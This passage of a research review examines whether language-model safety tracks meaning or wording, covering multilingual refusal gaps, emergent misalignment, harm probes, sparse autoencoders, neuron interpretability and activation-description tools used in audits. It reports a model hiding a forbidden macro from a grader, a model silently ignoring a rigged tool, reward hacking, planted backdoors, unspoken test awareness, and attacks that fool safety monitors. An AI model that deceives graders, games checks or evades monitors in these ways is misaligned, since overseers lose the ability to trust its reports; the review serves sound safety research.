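| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five tests of general ability changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Bach and colleagues report a comparison with Qi and colleagues' recovery training only for Llama-2, where that training did almost as well, at 0.8%.

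Both methods train the model's outputs, so their results count against the claim that only an internal target can extend safety beyond the opening of a response. But the repair was far from complete on Qwen-2.5, so an internal method might still do better on that model.

Bach and colleagues also report that the repaired Qwen-3 model reasoned about safety more often in its answers. Under attack, the number of responses that were safe and contained such reasoning rose from 9 to 196 out of 384. They see this as a sign of deliberation, and it could be, but a model that had only learned to write about safety in these situations would get the same count.

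### The same request in another language

Translation changes nearly every token of a request but keeps most of its meaning. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. High-resource languages such as English and Japanese each make up more than 1% of the archive, and low-resource languages such as Swahili and Khmer each make up less than 0.1%.

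On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The drop from high- to low-resource languages was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, from 85.6% to 28.8%, and smallest for Gemma-2-9B, from 94.5% to 70.3%. In low-resource languages, the models still answered most harmless requests, refusing only 9.8%. Another model judged whether each response was a refusal, and it agreed with human labels 92.5% of the time. It wrongly counted responses as refusals more often than it missed real ones, so the true refusal rates would be somewhat lower.

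Similarly, work from 2024 found that models that had learned to refuse requests in one grammatical form did not always refuse them in another.

Evidence of a language gap in larger commercial models is mixed. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The test had only 14 prompts per language, so one answer changes a rate by about seven points. The English prompts were blunt, while the others placed the request in a cultural or historical setting, so the framing changed along with the language. The scoring also relied mainly on English refusal phrases and could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. These figures justify running a better test but don't reliably measure the size of the gap.

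Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *ROK-FORTRESS*, repeating an older multilingual safety test on 13 models and collecting 81,900 responses in ten languages. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was below one point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *ROK-FORTRESS* states that it was within one point for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also reports a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Some other models had large gaps, including 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

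Results also depend on the test. Gemma-2-9B had a gap of only 0.7 points here, but its refusal rate fell by 24 points in Aziz and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different languages, and Aziz and colleagues counted refusals rather than unsafe answers.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. They wrote 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety in English and Korean, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much harmful content it contained. Switching from English to Korean lowered the average score by about ten points. The original prompts used elaborate tricks refined in English against American models, and translation may have made those tricks less effective.

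To check, the researchers reduced every task to a plain request of one or two sentences. The average language effect then shrank to 0.9 points, but closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while the five open models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often.

Extra caution in Korean is also a failure to follow meaning, even if it improves a model's harm score. Refusals of harmless requests rose too, and in some cases roughly doubled. A model that is more cautious simply because a request is in Korean is responding to form.

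### When narrow training spreads

The tests so far show safety failing to generalise when the wording changes, but in emergent misalignment, bad behaviour generalises much further than its training data would suggest. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and had no comments or explanations. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

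In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but changed the user's message to ask explicitly for flawed code, for instance for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The code would harm an unsuspecting user only in the original data, so the researchers suggest that the assistant's apparent intent drives the broad misalignment.

If that is right, output-level training changed something very like a concept. The loss had no term for intent or harm, yet the training altered the model's behaviour on many subjects. A second control also supports this interpretation. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad misalignment, while the insecure-code models still refused most such requests. The trait that spread was therefore something other than a lower rate of refusal.

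How far misalignment spreads also depends on the form of the prompt. When Betley and colleagues asked the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template, misaligned answers became more common, even in models that had seemed unaffected. They also trained models on number sequences generated by a model that had been instructed to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts.

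Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) separated format from content more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the substance. Changing only the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average across their models and datasets. They also added a few random tokens to the end of the test questions. Average scores for how harmful or "evil" the answers were varied with the choice of tokens, by 51.5 to 74.1 points on a 100-point scale depending on the model. Random tokens should not have such a large effect on a model with a stable, general disposition to do harm.

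Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that the original model already represents as similar to the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and its misalignment score after fine-tuning was −0.73. This figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and the scores themselves are rough, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the judge and human raters. When they instead told models without the fine-tuning to act evil, the correlation with distance was close to zero on average. They take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. However, the correlations varied widely, and in one of the four models the evil instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning.

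Misbehaviour may spread more between similar tasks than between similar subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved more when tutoring, across subjects, than models trained on bad critiques. It also found that training on good behaviour could reverse the misalignment even when the good examples did not match the original data. This is easier to explain if the bad training changed something shared between tasks.

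A June 2026 paper on what it calls the Piggyback Hypothesis traces part of the spread to the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. Because these tokens appear in every conversation, any bad behaviour that fine-tuning attached to them would show up on every subject, and an observer could mistake it for a change in the model's values. This can't be the whole explanation, because the insecure-code control also used exchanges between a user and an assistant, and its misalignment did not spread in the same way. Something about the content must determine whether the behaviour spreads, even if the template contributes.

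Models described as "broadly" misaligned may not all have acquired the same trait. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently, and the rates, as usually measured, depended on the choice of questions, judge and threshold.

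### Interpreting passes and failures

Behavioural tests can refute the claim that a model's safety follows a concept. If the claim is true, the model will treat two requests with the same meaning the same way, so a reliable difference in treatment is enough to reject the claim for that model and that range of requests. But keeping the meaning fixed is difficult. Faruna's prompts changed framing as well as language, and moving a request from Dallas to Incheon changes which laws apply.

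Passing such a test cannot confirm the claim. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model may have learned to notice harmful content and stop, or it may have learned only that a refusal can interrupt this kind of text at any point, which is all its training examples required. More tests in unfamiliar forms would rule out some simpler explanations, and matched harmless requests would catch a model that refuses everything unusual. But some forms will always remain untested, and Santos-Grueiro's result shows that a model able to detect a test can pass it for that reason alone.

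A failure is ambiguous in a different way. Aziz and colleagues point out that when a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may not have recognised the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. These failures call for different remedies, but the model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

A model's written reasoning sometimes helps to show whether it missed a harm or detected it and complied anyway. Lee and colleagues examined cases where a model was safe in one version of a task and unsafe in another. In about a third of those with visible reasoning, the model identified the trick in the request and still complied. But many models show no reasoning, and a model can detect a harm without writing about it.

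Aziz and colleagues computed a harm direction from activations in high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in several languages where the model usually failed to refuse harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which these models refuse.

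## Measuring concepts with probes, sparse autoencoders and neurons

Aziz and colleagues' harm scores suggest that models often detect the harm in requests they go on to answer. This interpretation is correct only if the scores track harm itself rather than something that tends to accompany it. The same doubt applies to every tool that measures concepts from activations.

### Information that is present and information that is used

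A linear probe learns a list of weights w and an offset b from activations that people have labelled as containing a concept or lacking it. For an activation x it estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p = σ(x·w + b)

Training minimises −log p on the positive examples and −log(1 − p) on the negative ones, while the language model itself stays frozen.

If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, and a weighted sum can extract it. The model may not use that information, however. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both equal to 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the later layers use only the first. A probe trained on the second coordinate would never make a mistake, but changing that coordinate would not affect whether the model refuses. To find out what a model uses, researchers need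 to intervene on its activations, as a later section describes.

A probe can also be accurate without detecting the intended concept. If every harmful training example is a question and every harmless one is a command, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting questions. A property that varies with the label but isn't the concept is called a confound. Confounds are hard to avoid in work on harm because researchers tend to take harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, whose writers had different habits.

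### A harm probe can learn wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined how much of the success of harm probes is explained by confounds. They trained classifiers to separate one dataset of harmful prompts from one dataset of harmless prompts, using the last-layer activation at each prompt's last token in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

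The classifiers were much less accurate on harmful prompts from other datasets. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on one new dataset and to 29.0% on another for a Llama-3.1-8B classifier. One classifier for Gemma-3-27B recognised none of the harmful prompts in a new dataset.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers mislabelled most of these harmless prompts. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts without changing their meaning, and most of the errors disappeared. The table gives the results for one dataset, AdvBench.

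| Model | Original harmful prompts classified correctly | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The classifiers' outputs mostly stayed the same when a prompt's meaning changed, but flipped when its phrasing changed. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained violent words, such as the question about killing a Python process.

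Two of the study's other results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A simple classifier that uses only counts of words and short phrases, not activations, scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar datasets. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, scored 94–98%. Wording was therefore enough to tell the datasets apart, although a probe could in principle have used something better.

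Wang and colleagues conclude that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Their training data included no harmless prompts written in the style of harmful ones, so the classifiers were not penalized for relying on style. Changing the layer or the type of classifier helped little, but the obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts of this kind to the training data.

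The collapse on new datasets may also look worse than it is, because accuracy depends on the cutoff. Suppose a probe classifies any request scoring above 5 as harmful, and in a new dataset every harmful request scores 4 and every harmless one scores 1. The probe misses every harmful request, even though it scores them all higher than the harmless ones. The AUC, a common measure that avoids this problem, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request outscores a randomly chosen harmless one.

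When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could apparently make a judgement that the probes failed to recover. But the researchers used the original prompts, whose wording reveals the answer, so the comparison would be more convincing with cleaned prompts.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and applied a probe to the activation at the instruction's last token. They then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the reply. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its ceiling.

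An instruction to sort messages into classes "A" and "B", with no hint of what the letters stood for, did nearly as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore came from asking for a classification, and naming the concept helped mainly when the probe had to keep false alarms down to 1%. Success on an unfamiliar dataset rules out confounds specific to the training datasets, but not habits that writers of attacks share everywhere. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

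The same caution applies to concepts other than harm. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) and presents probes that detect it in real time. Such probes can be useful monitors whatever the signal represents. Saying that models "know" is a stronger claim, because the signal could accompany cheating either because the model recognises what it is doing or because certain tasks invite cheating. Comparing honest and dishonest attempts at the same task is one way to separate these explanations.

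### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A probe can find only the concept that its labels define. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function φ sets most entries of z to zero. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe, training minimises

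‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for using another feature. Each feature has a fixed direction in the decoder, and researchers usually treat that direction as representing a concept.

Neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty of λ for each active feature depends on what the features mean. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Using both features reconstructs the activation exactly and gives a loss of 2λ. Using only the first leaves an error of 1 and gives a loss of 1 + λ. If λ is 0.5, keeping both features gives the lower loss, 1 instead of 1.5. If λ is 2, dropping the second gives the lower loss, 3 instead of 4, even if the second feature represents harm.

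A third option is a single feature pointing along (0.89, 0.45), which reconstructs the same activation exactly with a penalty of only λ. If two concepts often occur together in these proportions, training favours merging them. A low loss therefore shows that a few features per token can approximate the activations, but not whether those features match human concepts or whether the reconstruction error contains something important.

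### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders attracted much interest after Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features work better than simpler methods for detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it.

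They took their concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they generated 72 texts that contained it and 72 that didn't. The detection test included difficult negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense, so a method that had learned only the word would make mistakes. The training of Wang and colleagues' probes lacked this kind of control.

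For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by strengthening the concept so much that the text becomes incoherent.

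Simple methods based on labelled examples, such as the difference between two averages, were best at detecting concepts. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. The sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from their own feature labels.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results too. Its autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. By December the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards methods that solve a specific safety problem, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

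Jørgensen and Hansen have since argued that *AxBench* underestimated the autoencoders because the existing feature labels were poor. They relabelled the features by matching them to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, the features steered a model almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, though prompting still did better.

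Their method discarded features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. The result is good evidence that an autoencoder contains some features that steer well. A safety team has a harder problem, because it needs a feature for a particular concept, such as deception. The new labels also required labelled data, which removes part of the method's original advantage.

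Work on sparse autoencoders continues, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. But taking models apart into interpretable components is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

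### Do concept labels survive small changes?

A monitor that relies on feature labels also needs those labels to be stable. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single-token changes that would make the features misleading. They tried to make a text's features resemble those of an unrelated text in one version of the attack, and to switch one chosen feature on or off in another.

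They measured resemblance by the overlap between the most active features of the two texts. If each text has 50 active features and the two share 10, the overlap is 0.2. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. They ran the attacks on autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, using several kinds of text, and most of the attacks worked. The language model's own activations changed little, which suggests that much of the fragility comes from the autoencoder.

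Changing one token often changes the meaning of a text substantially, as when "bomb" replaces "bread" in a request for instructions, but Li and colleagues assume the change is slight. A good set of features should respond to such a change, so the small effect on the model's activations is better evidence of a problem than the small edit to the text. Their attack also uses gradients from the model and the autoencoder, which someone who can only send prompts wouldn't have. The finding matters most for monitors that must withstand an attacker with a copy of the system, and less for researchers who read features on ordinary text.

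### Equal refusals, different activations

The theoretical case for concept-level alignment assumes that models with the same outputs can differ internally. To test this, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, trained two copies of each of three Qwen1.5 models from 2024, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned from 1,000 examples of harmful compliance and then received the same safety training. On a standard test, attacks almost never succeeded against either copy.

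The researchers compared the activations using a Jacobian lens. It multiplies an intermediate activation by a matrix that maps it to the model's final layer, then applies the model's output step to score every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are a rough list of what the activation makes available at that point. The researchers made these lists at four points in each response to 800 harmful prompts.

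An automated judge decided whether each word on a list was a concrete concept relevant to the prompt. It was not told which model the list came from. A second pass separated words for harmful goals and methods from words that express a safe response or recognition of a hazard. Only the first group counted towards the main measure.

At all three sizes, the copies with previous harmful training had more of these words on their lists on average. The largest average gap was 0.106 words per list, or roughly one extra word for every nine lists, in the 4-billion-parameter model. In that model, the gap was close to zero in the first layer and reached 0.255 near the middle. When all the copies then received the same new harmful training, those that had been trained this way before started to comply sooner.

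The pairs therefore differed in a way that the refusal test had missed, and this matters in practice because they also responded differently to further training. The lens measurements are less conclusive than the behaviour. Each model's lists come from its own responses, so different styles of refusal could account for part of the gap. Human checkers confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms, but they were checking relevance. The main result also depends on how the judge distinguished harmful methods from hazard recognition. In one example, the lens returned "phishing" while the model refused a request about deception. A model might need that concept to carry out the request, but would also need it to see why it should refuse.

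It is also unclear whether the extra words are related to the later relapse, since both could be separate effects of the same harmful training. The experiment does not show how often an ordinary safety-trained model has hidden traces of this kind, because the researchers put them there. The next section covers other readouts, which describe activations in sentences instead of single words.

### The dispute over basic units

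Sparse autoencoders exist largely because researchers thought that individual neurons were too confusing to read. The feed-forward update in each layer is a sum over neurons,

update = Σ_i a_i · w_i

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is a fixed vector. If each neuron had one clear role, researchers could read a model's concepts straight from these parts without training a second network.

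Early evidence was discouraging because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent one concept along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two directions are orthogonal, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each concept its own axis. Adding a third concept would create superposition, because no rotation could give three concepts separate axes in two dimensions.

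In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. The standard example of superposition came from an image model that Cammarata had studied with a colleague. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Improving the model's architecture, without adding neurons or changing the training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Smaller versions of the network had broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many types of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

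On this account, neurons that look polysemantic usually started with one idea and expanded to related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. The preliminary count of mostly single-purpose neurons in Qwen3-32B, mentioned earlier, comes from the same essay. Another 7% or so were classed as having two related functions, and 2–4% were left unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on what counts as one function and how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

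Others have tested parts of this picture more formally. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units that control whether a model writes "is" or "are". Their test replaces the activation of every unit outside the set with its average, and then measures how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains:

faithfulness = (m_set − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

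Here m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, and "none" means that every unit has its average value. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for "none" and 3.6 for the chosen set, faithfulness is 0.9.

For verb agreement, a set of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made it as compact as the best sets of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured the feed-forward layer's output, where all the neurons' vectors have been added together. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the sets about 100 times smaller, and a better method of choosing neurons closed the rest of the gap. However, verb agreement is simple grammar, and harmfulness may involve many more parts of a model.

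In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire ran broader tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge given that description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

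The 95% is less impressive because the comparison passages were random text. A description as vague as "medicine" would separate the passages that most activate a neuron from random ones, even if the neuron responds only to drug doses. Difficult negatives like those in *AxBench* would be a stricter test. A small average loss can also hide a large effect on rare behaviour, which safety researchers care about most. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

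### Neurons as safety tools

In November 2026, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

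One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. A description based only on what makes the neuron fire doesn't mention John. The neuron is easy to interpret from its output, but the two cases share only a word and have no common meaning, so it doesn't represent a concept in the sense that concept-level alignment needs.

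Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on safety tasks. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them and Jacobian lens readings of their outputs.

Neurons chosen this way mostly beat keyword or similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but in most cases they did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Part of the classifiers' advantage could come from learning the wording of their datasets, as Wang and colleagues' probes did, so it would be more useful to compare scores on unfamiliar and cleaned text. Steering by adding a neuron's output vector worked about as well as trained methods.

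Shone and Dunlap also compared every neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models contained planted problems, including backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger) and emergent misalignment. They found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had from pretraining, and that the changes helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Comparing neurons could have an important advantage over using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, because the autoencoder's features may fit the fine-tuned model less well. The later discussion of training on internal representations covers a further case study, on methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

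These results don't make learned features redundant. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a feed-forward layer's computation. Many transcoder features each copied a single neuron. The others varied between training runs and didn't closely match the layer's own computation, but they represented many interpretable concepts that had no neuron of their own.

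Studying those leftover features could settle the dispute. Defenders of superposition need to show that the same features reappear in separate training runs, and that later parts of the model read each one as a unit. Cammarata knows of no published second example of the pattern that the car and dog neurons seemed to show, and one clear case in a current language model would greatly strengthen the argument for superposition. Defenders of neurons need to define in advance what counts as one job, have other people rate the neurons, and predict activations on closely related passages. They also need to account for the concepts that transcoders find and single neurons lack.

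Both sides could be partly right about harm. A model might have thousands of readable neurons for poisons, weapons, threats and forged documents but none for harm in general. Researchers would then still need a direction or a trained classifier to combine them, and would again have to check whether it had learned the concept or the wording of its examples.

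## Reading the concepts of released models

Staff who audit a new model before release often don't know which concepts to probe for. In 2026 Anthropic published two tools that describe the contents of an activation in ordinary words, and it has used both on its commercial Claude models.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives a single activation x from the model under study and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only that description and produces an estimate x̂ of the activation. Training lowers the average of

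‖x − x̂‖²

so the pair works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of English in place of the list of features.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never received a mid-layer activation as an input, so the researchers begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

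Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser, which samples descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning to rebuild activations from those descriptions. A KL penalty helps keep the text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

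where x̄ is the average activation. Take two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The first stage of training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers built such systems for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each reading a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. They tested the systems on five tasks where they knew in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the context. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 system went from 83% to 86% on one classification task. That system scored best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest FVE, so FVE is a poor guide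 to which system is more useful. The tests support the claim that descriptions become more informative with training. But a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests don't establish that the descriptions reveal anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The loss measures how closely one activation matches another, not whether the description is true. If the verbaliser wrote "harmful" wherever it now writes "harmless", and vice versa, and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the reconstructions would be as good as before, but every statement about harm would be wrong.

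Such a private code is a real possibility. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in the finished systems. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

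Invented detail is the bigger problem in practice. For an activation from a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included the title of a chronicle that wasn't in the text. When a title is wrong but of the right kind, the reconstruction is still close to the true activation. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the effect of a deletion is weak evidence of whether any single claim is true.

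The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, since both kinds of claim were true more often. Repetition filters out random inventions but does less against systematic bias. The training procedure is an obvious source of such bias, because the verbaliser was first trained on another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking. The checks also covered only claims about the input text. Nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's suspicions or intentions is correct, and the verbaliser, a full language model, could infer such things instead of reading them from the activation. A linear probe is much less capable of such inference.

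### Cases from the audits

Some descriptions led to predictions that the auditors could check. Early training versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt's one plausible cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This made them suspect that someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such data when they searched for it.

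In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which traces the influence of autoencoder features on an output, supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. The graph doesn't settle whether the model intended to deceive.

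An audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a training episode in which the model used a macro that its instructions forbade and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to the descriptions, the variable was a way to mislead a grader. None of this appeared in the model's visible reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by changing a few words, passing the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and steering the model with the difference between the results. In their most informative experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always chose an even number without mentioning the reward. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made the model choose odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect.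 The edit didn't name the number the model should choose, so it must have altered something earlier in the decision. But the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Auditors can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a safety test, but the model may represent that suspicion internally without writing it down. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

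To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as aware if a grading model found awareness in any description. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 hand-labelled descriptions. More than 5% of responses were counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated its awareness. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

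Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%, so results just above 5% are weak evidence. The method also found less awareness in the blackmail test than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long response. Even tokens right beside an open statement of suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention the suspicion.

Since nobody can observe the model's belief directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements moved when the belief ought to change. As expected, the rates were higher on tests than in ordinary use. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several differences were within the noise. A verbaliser that only detected exam-like text would produce both results. In some coding tests the descriptions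 named the benchmark, but this could just be recognition of a familiar format.

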